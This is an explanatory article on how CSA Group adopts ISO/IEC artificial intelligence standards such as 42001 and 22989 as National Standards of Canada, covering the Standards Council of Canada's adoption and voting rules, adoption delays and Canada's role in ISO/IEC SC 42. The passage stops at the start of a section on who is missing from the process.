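# CSA Group's adoption of ISO/IEC artificial intelligence standards in Canada

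## How does an international AI standard become a National Standard of Canada?

CSA Group, the Canadian Standards Association, adopts international standards for artificial intelligence (AI) by republishing them as National Standards of Canada. It leaves the international committee's technical text unchanged and adds its own preface, designation and date. The best-known example is CSA ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization should manage its development or use of AI. The international text dates from December 2023 and the Canadian edition from March 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, which shares the initials CSA and also publishes on AI, is not involved in these adoptions.

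### The organizations involved

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both non-governmental organizations, jointly develop international AI standards. ISO covers most fields, and its members are national standards bodies. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and its members are national committees. Their joint committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, assigns particular subjects to subcommittees, and AI belongs to subcommittee 42 (SC 42). According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). SC 42 writes AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that are developing applications of AI.

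The Standards Council of Canada (SCC), a federal Crown corporation, is Canada's member body at ISO and sponsors the Canadian national committee of the IEC. Parliament established it in 1970 to promote voluntary standardization, according to SCC's *Canadian Standards Development Program Overview* (2017). Canada was involved in 305 ISO technical committees and 112 at the IEC, according to SCC's annual report (2025). In 2020, Canadian experts on SC 42 proposed the standard that became ISO/IEC 42001, according to SCC (cited under its French name, Conseil canadien des normes, 2024).

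SCC leaves the development of national standards to several organizations it accredits, including CSA Group and the IEEE Standards Association, the standards arm of the engineering society IEEE. Some developers write Canadian AI standards from scratch. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Public Review Open* announced a draft, CAN/DGSI 128, on the use of AI in universities, research centres, libraries and archives. Only an accredited developer may adopt an ISO or IEC document as a National Standard of Canada. Because ISO and IEC hold copyright in their texts, the developer must also sign a licensing agreement with SCC to distribute the adopted standard.

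The Standards Council of Canada's *Requirements & Guidance* (2019) defines a standard as a document that a recognized body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, and no single participant has a veto. A regulation contains mandatory rules from a public authority, whereas a National Standard of Canada is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

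### From notice of intent to publication

CSA ISO/IEC 42001 was published just before Canada's rules for adopting international standards changed. Adoptions were governed by the Standards Council of Canada (SCC)'s *Requirements & Guidance* (2017), alongside its 2019 accreditation rules. Some copies of the adoption rules are dated 2021, but SCC changed only the design that year. On March 6, 2025, SCC's governing body approved a single replacement for both documents, version 6 of *Exigences et lignes directrices du CCN* (Conseil canadien des normes, 2025). The German standards institute's catalogue entry, *CSA ISO/IEC 42001* (DIN, 2025), dates the Canadian edition to March 1, 2025. The route described below is therefore the one that applied to 42001, and most of it remains in version 6.

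A developer begins by identifying who in Canada needs the standard. If an international standard exists or is nearly finished, the developer must base the Canadian one on all or the relevant parts of it. Exceptions include cases where the international standard offers too little protection or doesn't suit Canada's basic climate or geography. These exceptions matter more for building materials than for AI terminology, so adoption is the obvious choice for much of SC 42's output.

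The developer then files a notice of intent in SCC's public database. The notice includes the document's number, title and scope, the reason for the project, a contact and a subject code. SCC checks that the notice is complete and publishes it on a weekly schedule. Other accredited developers have 15 business days to object that the project duplicates a standard or work already under way. If one objects, SCC convenes a discussion between the two organizations. If they can't agree, SCC decides, using criteria that include the needs of the standard's main users.

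These notices can contain little that is specific to the Canadian adoption. The Conseil canadien des normes' *Ingénierie du logiciel et des systèmes* reproduces CSA Group's notice for ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI-based systems. The scope is detailed, but CSA Group took it from the international document. The stated reason for the project is to keep Canadian requirements aligned with international ones, which could apply to a standard on almost any subject. CSA Group handles many such projects. A single page of the Standards Council of Canada's *Notices of Intent* lists twenty of its ISO/IEC adoptions in a row, nineteen as new standards and one as a new edition.

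Public review comes next. Under the 2017 rules, the developer had to hold one before adopting a full International Standard, but could choose whether to hold one for lesser documents. Of these, technical specifications and technical reports matter most for AI. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification when a full standard may follow later, but the technology is not ready or support or consensus is lacking. A technical report contains a different kind of information from a standard.

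After the review, the developer's technical committee votes. The developer then conducts at least one more level of internal review to check that the committee followed SCC's rules. Finally, the developer publishes the standard and notifies the public.

SCC recommends running the national process alongside the international one. A diagram in the 2017 rules shows the two tracks. On the international track, a proposal passes through working and committee drafts, a five-month technical vote and a two-month approval vote on the final draft. On the national track, the developer files its notice of intent early, comments on the international drafts, decides whether to adopt, and holds a two-month public review. If everything goes to plan, the Canadian and international editions come out together. This is guidance, so a developer can publish later without breaking a rule. CSA Group's edition of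 42001 came out about fifteen months after the international one.

After publishing an adopted standard, the developer follows the international review cycle. Under version 6, the developer of a Canadian standard on a periodic schedule files a notice of maintenance within five years and schedules the work within three more years. Adopted standards have no separate Canadian schedule like this. When ISO and IEC amend the text, the developer can adopt the amendment through a new notice of intent and a committee vote. The clauses that apply to amendments do not include public review.

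### How the committee votes

The 2017 rules set a different threshold for each kind of document:

- An International Standard needed yes votes from more than half of all members eligible to vote, and from at least two thirds of the votes cast.
- A technical specification needed two thirds of the votes cast.
- A technical report needed yes votes from a majority of all eligible members.

An invented committee of 30 eligible members shows how the thresholds work.

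| Vote | Yes, share of all members | Yes, share of votes cast | International Standard | Technical specification | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 yes, 5 no | 50% | 75% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 16 yes, 4 no | 53% | 80% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 16 yes, 9 no | 53% | 64% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 8 yes, 3 no | 27% | 73% | Fails | Passes | Fails |

If 15 of the 30 members vote yes, 5 vote no and 10 don't vote, the International Standard fails. Three quarters of the voters support it, but it needs a yes from more than half of the membership. One more yes would carry it. Not voting therefore works against an International Standard or a technical report, whereas a technical specification could pass with 8 votes out of 30. Somewhat oddly, a technical report, which contains almost no requirements, needed broader turnout than a technical specification, which may well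 become a full standard.

### Endorsement, republication and the degree of change

A developer can adopt a document by endorsement or republication. In an endorsement, the developer issues a separate notice confirming that the document went through a Canadian consensus process and meets Canadian needs, and the international publication remains the only text. In a republication, the developer produces a new national document, which is either a reprint or a translation of the international text. CSA ISO/IEC 42001 appears to be a republication, since it has a CSA preface and its own designation.

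The developer must also declare how closely the Canadian document matches the original. An identical adoption (IDT) makes no change to technical content. A modified adoption (MOD) contains national deviations, each of which the developer must identify and explain.

| | Editorial changes | Changes of structure | Technical deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, by endorsement | No | No | No |
| Identical, by republication | Yes | No | No |
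| Modified, by republication | Yes | Yes, if readers can still compare the texts easily | Yes, with explanations |

SCC advises developers to minimize technical deviations. Even when a committee finds an error in the international text, SCC recommends adding a national footnote with the correct information and notifying the international organization.

### Reading the CSA preface

The preface reproduced in CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 42001-2025* (2025) is short, and almost every phrase in it corresponds to one of SCC's rules.

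It opens with the statement that standards development in information technology "is harmonized with international standards development". SCC likewise recommends that the developer's technical committee line up with the Canadian committee that follows the international work. The next sentence identifies CSA Group's Technical Committee on Information Technology (TCIT) as the body that does both jobs. Through TCIT, Canadians serve as SCC's mirror committee for JTC 1, the committee that forms Canada's positions and votes there. The people who approve an adoption thus belong to the same structure that took part in the international drafting. This is efficient, but it makes the Canadian approval less of an independent second look than a reader might assume.

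TCIT, under a CSA steering committee for information and communications technology, reviewed the International Standard and "deemed [it] acceptable for use in Canada". The preface doesn't give the criteria for that judgment or describe what the reviewers considered. TCIT then approved the text "without modification". This makes it an identical adoption, meaning the Canadian edition has the same requirements as ISO/IEC 42001:2023.

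According to the preface, CSA Group developed the standard in compliance with SCC's requirements and published it as a National Standard of Canada. SCC set the requirements, but TCIT alone gave the technical approval.

This is stock wording. Apart from the standard's number, it matches phrase for phrase the preface in CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 22989*, the adopted standard on AI terminology. The wording is good evidence of who approved the document and of its formal status, but it gives little evidence that anyone examined how 42001 in particular would work in Canada.

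### Decoding the designation

In the designation CSA ISO/IEC 42001:25, "CSA" identifies the Canadian publisher, "ISO/IEC 42001" is the international number, and "25" is the year of the Canadian edition, 2025. The year of the international text appears after the title, in the words "Adopted ISO/IEC 42001:2023". The Canadian edition uses the 2023 text, but a buyer who sees only "42001:25" could easily take it for a newer version of the international standard. Some sellers write the same designation as CSA ISO/IEC 42001-2025. The letters TS or TR before the number mark a technical specification or a technical report.

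Some catalogues also put "CAN/" in front of the designation. One reseller lists a 2026 adoption on machine learning hardware as CAN/CSA-ISO/IEC TR 17903, while the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue of AI standards, lists the same document as CSA ISO/IEC TR 17903. SCC's rules let a developer use the prefix when the developer and its committee consider it necessary. A standard can be a National Standard of Canada without it, as CSA ISO/IEC 42001 is. It is unclear why the catalogues differ, but the most likely explanation is that some sellers apply an older CSA naming pattern to every Canadian standard. Searching by the international number avoids the problem.

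### What changed in March 2025

Version 6 moved the adoption rules into a section of the general accreditation rules and dropped the separate voting thresholds. The general rule still applies, and it requires yes votes from more than half of the voting members and two thirds of the votes cast. On its face, every adopted document now has to meet the test that once applied only to International Standards. The technical specification that passed by 15 to 5 in the example above would fail today, and so would the technical report that passed by 16 to 9. However, version 6 treats a no vote without reasons as a vote not cast. If two of the report's nine opponents gave no reasons, the result would be 16 out of 23, or 70%, and the report would pass.

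The section on adoptions also no longer contains the clause that made public review optional for lesser documents, which leaves the general requirement of at least 60 calendar days, or 45 for urgent matters of health, safety or the environment. SCC may not have intended either change, since the document's revision history describes version 6 as a consolidation of the adoption rules and lists no new voting or review requirement for adoptions.

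Other changes are plainly deliberate, and SCC drafted most of them for a version 5 that it approved in September 2024 but never published. Notices of intent must now be bilingual, and a developer may not file one merely to reserve a subject for later. If the project has not cleared the proposal stage within six months, the developer must publish the notice again. Each developer must also have a process for assessing how a standard affects people of different genders, and must include a statement on that assessment in the standard. It is unclear how much this process can achieve for an identical adoption, because the committee cannot alter the technical text.

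SCC also rewrote the rule on official languages. The 2019 rules called for publication in English and French unless there was no need for both among stakeholders, users or regulators, and none related to health and safety. Version 6 sets a firmer default, that all National Standards of Canada be published in both languages, but allows a single-language edition whenever stakeholders have expressed no need for the other. A developer that receives requests for the missing language must treat them with due diligence and move to simultaneous publication if it finds a need.

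When adopting an ISO or IEC standard, the developer uses those organizations' French translation if one exists. If none exists, the developer produces one according to stakeholders' needs. The new rules therefore still allow an AI standard to be adopted in English alone, provided that its opening pages carry a notice in French that the standard is available only in English.

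## Which SC 42 standards has CSA Group adopted, and how quickly?

CSA Group has adopted all four of SC 42's best-known standards, which cover terminology, machine learning, risk management and management systems. For the three whose month of publication is known, the Canadian edition came out 8 to 15 months after the international one. CSA Group has also adopted at least a dozen more specialized AI documents, several of them in 2026.

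| Canadian edition | Subject | International text | Canadian date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA ISO/IEC 22989:23 | AI concepts and terminology | July 2022 | March 2023 | 8 months |
| CSA ISO/IEC 23053:23 | Framework for AI systems that use machine learning | June 2022 | 2023 | 7 to 18 months |
| CSA ISO/IEC 23894:24 | Guidance on AI risk management | February 2023 | March 2024 | 13 months |
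| CSA ISO/IEC 42001:25 | AI management system | December 2023 | March 2025 | 15 months |

The international dates are certain because each Canadian title includes the month when the adopted text was published. The Canadian months are harder to find because CSA Group's store gives only a year, as in its entry for *CSA ISO/IEC 22989:23* (2023). The catalogue of the German standards institute, DIN, which supplied the date for 42001, gives March 1, 2023, for CSA Group's edition of 22989. DIN's publishing arm dates *CSA ISO/IEC 23894* (2024) to March 1, 2024.

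GlobalSpec, an engineering catalogue, lists an earlier date for CSA Group's edition of 22989, January 1, 2023, which would cut the delay to 6 months. That date is probably a placeholder for the year alone. Only the year is available for CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 23053-2023* (2023), so the table gives a range covering any date in 2023.

### Terminology, machine learning and risk

ISO/IEC 22989 defines and explains AI terms that writers of other standards can build on. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. This definition covers both chatbots and credit-scoring models, whatever technique they use. The standard also names the roles around an AI system, such as producer, provider and customer, and describes the system's life cycle from inception to retirement. CSA Group's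 edition applies to companies, government agencies and not-for-profit organizations. An earlier ISO/IEC AI vocabulary was adopted in Canada in 1996, two decades before SC 42 existed, but that adoption is no longer in force.

ISO/IEC 23053, which CSA Group adopted as *CSA ISO/IEC 23053*, is narrower: it provides a framework for describing a generic AI system that uses machine learning, including the system's components and their functions. It distinguishes the task, such as classification or clustering, from the model that performs it and the data that developers use to train and test that model. It covers supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and describes a pipeline from acquiring data to operating the finished model. A buyer and a supplier could use it to check that they mean the same thing by "validation data". The Canadian editions of 22989 and 23053 have 2023 in their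 designations, but both texts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on managing the risks of AI, builds on ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management. It keeps the same sequence, in which an organization identifies its risks, analyzes and evaluates them, decides how to treat them, and monitors the results. It adds lists of objectives that an AI system could compromise, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and of sources of risk, such as poor training data or a high level of automation. An annex matches risk management to the stages of the AI life cycle. According to the scope in CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 23894*, any organization can customize the guidance to its own context. Two companies could therefore both follow it and accept very different levels of risk.

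### The management system standard

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organization rather than to a single AI system. First Reference's *How does ISO/IEC 42001 impact AI governance?*, a Canadian explainer, describes an AI management system as the interacting elements an organization uses to set policies and objectives for AI, and the processes for achieving them. The scope of CSA Group's edition includes both organizations that provide AI products and those that only use them, such as a bank that buys a chatbot.

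The first three clauses cover scope, references and terms. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and have the same headings as ISO's other management system standards, including ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security.

| Clause | What the organization must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify the issues and interested parties that matter, and set the boundaries of the management system |
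| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat AI risks, assess the possible impact of AI systems on people and society, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documentation |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the risk and impact assessments when needed |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
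| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements, and keep improving the system |

Most of the AI-specific content is in clauses 6 and 8 and the annexes. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risk, in nine groups. The groups cover policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control is a process for recording the provenance of data, and another is a way for people to report concerns. Annex B explains how to implement each control. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D discusses using the management system in different sectors.

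An organization decides which of the 38 controls its risks require, compares its choices with Annex A to make sure it has overlooked nothing, and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it included and what it left out. It can also add its own controls. An auditor can use the statement to ask why a control is missing or to look for evidence that a listed one is in operation.

### Requirements and guidance

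ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Of the four main standards, 42001 is the one organizations seek certification to, because an outside auditor can check their conduct against its requirements. An auditor can ask to see the AI policy, the records of an impact assessment or the minutes of a management review. An auditor can't check conduct against 23894 in the same way because it contains guidance, but an organization can use that guidance to design the risk process that 42001 requires. The other two standards provide a common language.

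Even in 42001, the requirements concern processes. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum robustness for a model, so an organization could meet every clause and still deploy a system that performs badly, provided it had assessed the risks, recorded its decisions and acted on what it found.

### Other adoptions

The table below lists twelve further adoptions in order of their international dates. SC 42 wrote the originals alone, except for 38507, which it developed with SC 40, the JTC 1 subcommittee that handles IT governance.

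| Document | Subject | International text | Canadian date | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38507 | Governance of an organization's use of AI | 2022 | 2023 | Unknown |
| 8183 | Data life cycle | July 2023 | December 2024 | 17 |
| 5338 | AI system life cycle | December 2023 | December 2024 | 12 |
| 5339 | Guidance for AI applications | January 2024 | 2024 | 11 or fewer |
| TS 25058 | Evaluating the quality of AI systems | January 2024 | December 2024 | 11 |
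| 5392 | Knowledge engineering | March 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| TR 24030 | Use cases, second edition | April 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | April 2024 | 2026 | 21 or more |
| TR 17903 | Computing devices for machine learning | May 2024 | January 2026 (reseller's date) | 20 |
| 5259-4 | Data quality processes | July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 |
| TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | October 2024 | January 2026 (reseller's date) | 15 |
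| 5259-5 | Governance of data quality | February 2025 | 2026 | 11 or more |

*CSA ISO/IEC 38507* is for boards of directors and other governing bodies, and also offers guidance to executives, auditors and policymakers. Its exact date is unclear because SCC's database entry for *CSA ISO/IEC 38507:23* (2022) gives December 31, 2022, while the designation indicates 2023. The database date is most likely another placeholder for the year, perhaps moved back a day from January 1, 2023 by a time zone difference.

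Several of the others are closely related to 22989 and 23053. CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 5338* (2024) starts from two general standards on system and software life cycles and adds AI-specific processes from 22989 and 23053. The German catalogue dates CSA Group's edition to December 23, 2024. Where part of an AI system is ordinary software, an organization can use the general standards for that part. ISO/IEC 8183 offers a single framework over the many data life cycles already in use for purposes such as data quality, bias and governance (ISO/IEC, 2023). Of the adoptions whose month is certain, CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 8183* (2024) took the longest, at 17 months. Data quality has its own series, from which CSA Group has adopted *CSA ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), on processes, and *CSA ISO/IEC 5259-5:26* (2026), on governance.

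CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200:2026* (2026) is the technical specification that bears most directly on safety. It sets out principles and approaches for achieving and improving controllability, which ISO/IEC 22989 defines as the property that lets a human or another outside agent intervene in an AI system's functioning. TS 12791 describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias in two common kinds of machine learning task, classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting a quantity). The techniques apply throughout the system's life cycle (ISO/IEC, 2024). CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 25058* (2024) gives guidance on evaluating quality.

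The remaining documents are mostly for reference. CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 5339* (2024) gives general guidance for AI applications, and TR 24030 collects examples of AI uses in many fields. ISO/IEC 5392 describes the roles, activities and components of knowledge engineering, the branch of AI that represents knowledge in a form a computer can use. CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC TR 17903:2026* (2026) surveys hardware for machine learning.

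### The delays

SCC recommends publishing Canadian editions at the same time as the international ones, but none of the editions with a known publication month met that goal. The German catalogues give a month for seven of the sixteen Canadian editions, which came out 8 to 17 months after the international texts, with a median delay of 12 months. The 2026 editions of technical documents seem to have taken longer. Even if CSA Group published TS 8200 on the first day of 2026, the delay was almost 21 months.

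CSA Group's prefaces give no reason for the delays, but the dates suggest that it releases adoptions in batches. Its editions of 22989, 23894, 42001 and 5259-4 are all dated March 1, spread over three years, and TS 25058 and 8183 are both dated December 1, 2024. PlusStd's *Canadian Standards Association (CSA) Standards*, a reseller's catalogue, lists the two AI documents dated January 15, 2026, among CSA adoptions on video coding, databases and image formats from the same week. If there are batches, a document's delay depends partly on where in the cycle its international text appears. The international texts of 42001 and 5259-4 came out seven months apart, yet their Canadian editions have the same date. Batches can't explain everything, however, because ISO and IEC published 5338 and 42001 in the same month, but the Canadian edition of 5338 came out about ten weeks before that of 42001.

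Other countries have sometimes adopted the same text faster. INCITS (2024), the American committee for information technology standards, published its identical adoption of 5338 on September 9, 2024, more than three months before CSA Group. The gap is wider for 5259-5. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 5259.5:2025* (2025) followed the international standard by three months, whereas Canada's edition took at least 11. National committees had a nearly finished text four months before the international standard was published, since ISO/IEC (2024) opened voting on the final draft in October 2024.

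Canada adopted 42001 before much of Europe. Slovenia's national edition of the ISO/IEC (2023) text dates from October 2025, seven months after Canada's. CEN's European adoption, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, only reached the enquiry stage in November 2025, when national members comment and vote on a draft. Its catalogue entry shows a publication date in January 2028. The comparison is rough because a European standard has to replace conflicting national standards in every member country, and a Canadian adoption has no such effect abroad.

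### Catalogue errors and missing standards

The evidence for some of these adoptions is thin. PlusStd is the only source for the Canadian edition of TS 12791, and at least one of its other dates is wrong, because it dates CSA Group's edition of a random bit generation standard to January 2025, a month before the international text came out. Its date for TR 17903 is more credible, since the German catalogue also places that edition in 2026. The AI Standards Hub lists Canadian editions of 5392 and TR 24030 but gives no dates.

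A mistaken catalogue entry can also suggest an adoption that doesn't exist. The reseller Nimonik lists CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 24462:26* (2026) under the title of TR 17903, the overview of computing devices. The title is probably wrong, because Nimonik lists the document at 58 pages, while the German catalogue lists TR 17903 at 42. Counting AI adoptions by title alone would therefore count TR 17903 twice.

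Several notable SC 42 standards have no apparent Canadian edition. One is 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems on individuals and societies, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in May 2025. 42001 requires such assessments but leaves the method largely to the organization. The United States adopted 42005 the same year (INCITS, 2025). Another is 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organizations to 42001. A third is 24029-2, which explains how to use formal methods, a kind of mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023).

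The most puzzling absence is 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which defines a quality model for AI systems, meaning a set of characteristics for specifying and measuring quality. CSA Group adopted TS 25058, the guidance on evaluating AI systems against such a model, but apparently not 25059. A Canadian reader of TS 25058 would have to buy the international edition of 25059 for the model itself.

CSA Group may have adopted a standard that is missing from a catalogue, particularly while its 2026 editions are still reaching resellers. General lists of AI standards can also omit Canadian editions. Mondaq's *Standards for artificial intelligence products*, by a Canadian law firm, cites 22989, 5392 and 42001 by their international designations, although all three have Canadian editions. The Standards Council of Canada's database of notices of intent is a better place to look for editions in preparation.

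## How does Canada take part in writing the standards?

Canada takes part in SC 42 through a committee of volunteers. SCC submits the committee's positions as Canada's single vote. Canadians have also proposed new work, edited standards and led one of SC 42's working groups. Public sources don't show who administers the Canadian committee or who has chaired it since December 2025.

### Who can join

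Canada follows an ISO or IEC committee through a mirror committee with the same scope. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Directives Part 1* (2023) requires a mirror committee to have at least eight members, including a chair and a vice-chair, and to meet at least once a year.

Applicants must be Canadian citizens, permanent residents, temporary foreign workers in Canada, or people working abroad for a Canadian organization. They can't sit on another country's national body. According to *MC/ISO/IEC JTC 1*, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) recruitment page for SC 42's parent committee, they apply to SCC with a résumé and a letter explaining how their experience fits the committee's scope. SCC prefers people who have worked in the field within the past three years. It charges no membership fee and pays no salary. The committees work in English.

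SCC recommends that each committee represent all the relevant groups from a list of eight: industry, government, consumers, labour, academia, non-governmental organizations, standards developers, and bodies that test or certify. It sets no minimum number of seats for any group, so a committee made up mostly of industry employees could still meet the rules. Members must respond to every ballot and can be removed for missing three in a row.

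### How Canada forms its position

When ISO or IEC opens a ballot, SCC posts it on an online platform and sets a deadline two weeks before the international one. Committee members submit their votes and comments, and the chair combines them into a draft national position. Once the committee approves the draft, SCC reviews it and submits it to the international committee.

The committee can approve a position by consensus, by a lack of sustained opposition, or by a formal vote. In a formal vote, more than half of the members must vote, and at least two thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. Members from the same organization share one vote.

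This test is easier to pass than the one for adopting a standard in Canada. Suppose a mirror committee has 20 members from 20 organizations, and 8 vote yes, 3 vote no and 9 don't vote. The position passes with 73% of the votes cast, but the support of only 40% of the members. An adoption committee of the same size would reject the text on the same votes, because adoption needs a yes from more than half of all members.

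SCC treats mirror committee members who don't respond as not having objected to the position their colleagues put forward, whereas a missing vote on an adoption works against it. If the committee can't reach consensus, SCC advises it to consider abstaining on Canada's behalf.

### Participating and observing

SCC gives each mirror committee a status, which determines what Canada can do in the international committee.

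| | Participating | Observing |
|---|---|---|
| Receives documents and can comment | Yes | Yes |
| Attends international meetings | Required | Optional |
| Votes on every question put to the committee | Required | No |
| Nominates experts to working groups | Required | No |

SCC requires an observing committee to ask within 18 months either to become a participating committee or to disband. Under a separate option, federal, provincial and territorial regulators can have up to three people observe a committee's work without meeting the usual administrative requirements.

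Canada participates in SC 42 as a voting member rather than an observer. At the committee's full meeting (plenary) in October 2024, Canada and Germany abstained on a change to the scope of a project on lightweight AI systems, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). SC 42 also appointed Canadians as project editors at that meeting.

Canada has one vote in SC 42, the same as the United States or China. The committee had 49 participating and 26 observing members in 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). A country with about 2% of the votes can rarely decide a ballot, so Canada's influence depends more on what its experts propose and draft.

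### Experts and delegations

SC 42's working groups draft the standards, and more than 800 experts from all countries take part in its work. A Canadian expert must belong to the mirror committee. Candidates send SCC a statement of their expertise and a written declaration from their employer that they have enough time and money for the role. SCC makes the decision and may consult the mirror committee.

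For an international meeting, the chair of the mirror committee asks for volunteers and proposes a delegation, which SCC must approve. The head of the delegation presents and defends the agreed Canadian position. If a new item comes up without proper notice to Canadian stakeholders, the delegates must try to defer it until they can consult people at home. Each delegate reports back to the mirror committee within two weeks.

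Canadians who lead an international working group or edit a standard represent ISO or IEC while doing that work, but they remain members of the mirror committee and report to SCC.

SCC reimburses some travel costs after the meeting, but only for committees whose annual activity reports score highly enough. The money can't go to federal public servants or employees of standards developers. Volunteers therefore depend heavily on their employers, which makes it easier for a large company to take part than for a start-up.

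### Who runs the SC 42 mirror committee?

SCC manages some mirror committees itself and lets outside "administrating organizations" manage others. These organizations coordinate meetings, make sure members respond to ballots, and help the chair prepare national positions. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Directives Part 3* (2023), accredited standards developers qualify for this role automatically. CSA Group is therefore eligible, but would still have to apply to administer a particular committee and sign an agreement with SCC.

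TCIT, the CSA Group committee that approves the adoptions, also serves as Canada's mirror committee for JTC 1. Canada has a mirror committee for SC 42 too, though CSA Group's prefaces don't mention it. That committee has its own chair and its own workspace on SCC's platform, and SCC receives its applications. It is still unclear whether SCC or an outside organization runs it, because both kinds of committee use the platform and SCC receives applications for both.

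The SC 42 committee could be a subcommittee of TCIT, a separate committee that CSA Group administers, or one that SCC manages directly. The first two fit the wording of the prefaces better, but public sources do not show which is correct. Knowing this would help show how much the drafting and adopting committees overlap.

SCC recommends that developers harmonize the adopting and mirror committees, probably for practical reasons. Members who followed the international drafting already know why a clause is worded as it is and which Canadian objections failed. They also see the text early, whereas SCC gives committees that are considering adoption published standards but not drafts or international committee documents. Early access is especially useful for an identical adoption, because Canadians who want a different requirement have to ask for it while SC 42 is still drafting.

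### Canadian leaders in SC 42

Olivier Blais, co-founder of the Quebec company Moov AI, chaired the Canadian mirror committee from June 2023 to December 2025. According to *Member biographies*, published by the federal innovation and industry department (ISED), he then chose to focus on leading international work on evaluating the quality of AI systems. The biography doesn't name a successor, and it is unclear who chairs the committee now. Under SCC's rules, a chair can serve for up to six years, or nine with extensions. The committee recommends a candidate, and SCC appoints the chair.

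In October 2024, SC 42 reappointed Blais as editor of ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems. SC 42 was revising the standard at the time and aimed to publish the new edition in September 2026. CSA Group apparently hasn't adopted the 2023 edition, and may have decided to wait for the new one.

Another Canadian, Paul Cotton, led Working Group 1 (WG 1), which is responsible for foundational standards, from its creation in 2018 until the end of 2024. This group developed ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on AI management systems in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020, and approved a project plan that October. The standard was published three years later.

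Marta Janczarski of Ireland succeeded Cotton for the 2025–2027 term. The 2025 business plan lists SC 42's officers, including the leaders of its permanent and joint working groups, and none of them is Canadian. Canada had people in smaller roles. In October 2024, SC 42 made Tom Lebrun its representative to the ISO committee on graphical symbols and chose James Goel as one of its representatives to MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.

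### The 2024 proposal on terminology

In August 2024, Canada proposed that SC 42 coordinate the terminology used across its working groups. *Canada National Body Contribution* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) gives the reasons. SC 42 was producing standards quickly, and 42001 had extended its work into management systems. Projects increasingly overlapped with other fields, such as data quality, functional safety and legal compliance, which have their own vocabularies. Canada argued that inconsistent terms would confuse users, make systems less interoperable, and make new standards harder to draft.

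If two standards define a term differently, a company that uses both might collect evidence that satisfies one but not the other. ISO/IEC 22989 already supplied a common vocabulary, but SC 42 had no dedicated process for ensuring every project used it consistently.

Germany and France raised the issue before Canada did, in contributions on consistent terminology to the April 2023 plenary in Berlin. Canada's proposal described a process for achieving that consistency, covering each project from preliminary work to approval. The process would include guidance for editors, checks for conflicts between projects, tool development, and work with other ISO and IEC committees. Canada also wanted it to make the working groups more accountable for the terms they used.

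Canada's immediate request was only that SC 42 form a short-term group of national representatives during the October plenary in Versailles to recommend next steps. It nominated Nicholas Poirier to lead the group. The Canadian committee seems to have prepared the proposal in a hurry, since the document links to an internal discussion titled "call for review last minute Canadian contribution".

SC 42 did form a group on terminology, and the plenary acted on its recommendations without recorded opposition. The resolutions don't name the group's leader. The plenary gave WG 1 two tasks:

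- It was to consider the group's material and report back with recommendations in time for the April 2025 plenary.
- It was to plan an expert review of 22989, to take place 18 months before ISO's own scheduled review in 2027. That would put the expert review between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

SC 42 also asked its committee manager to consider adding terminology to the training for project editors and to propose a feature in ISO's drafting software for handling terms imported from other standards. It appointed Frederic Andres of Japan and a Canadian listed as "Nicolas Pourier" to coordinate with JTC 1's working group on vocabulary. "Pourier" is almost certainly a misspelling of Poirier, whose name appears correctly elsewhere in the same document.

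Canada therefore drew attention to the problem but did not get the oversight process it had proposed. The plenary left the question with one working group, which has no obvious authority over the others. The work did continue, and the 2025 business plan lists terminology among WG 1's priorities for the next 12 months and "continuous monitoring of terminology and concepts" among its priorities for the next 36.

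### Who is missing from the process

In January 2023, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, completed *Discerning signal from noise*, a paper for SCC on Canada's role in AI standards. The paper argued that Canada's domestic market is too small to sustain its AI industry. Canadian companies need access to foreign markets, so Canada has a strong interest in shaping the standards used there.

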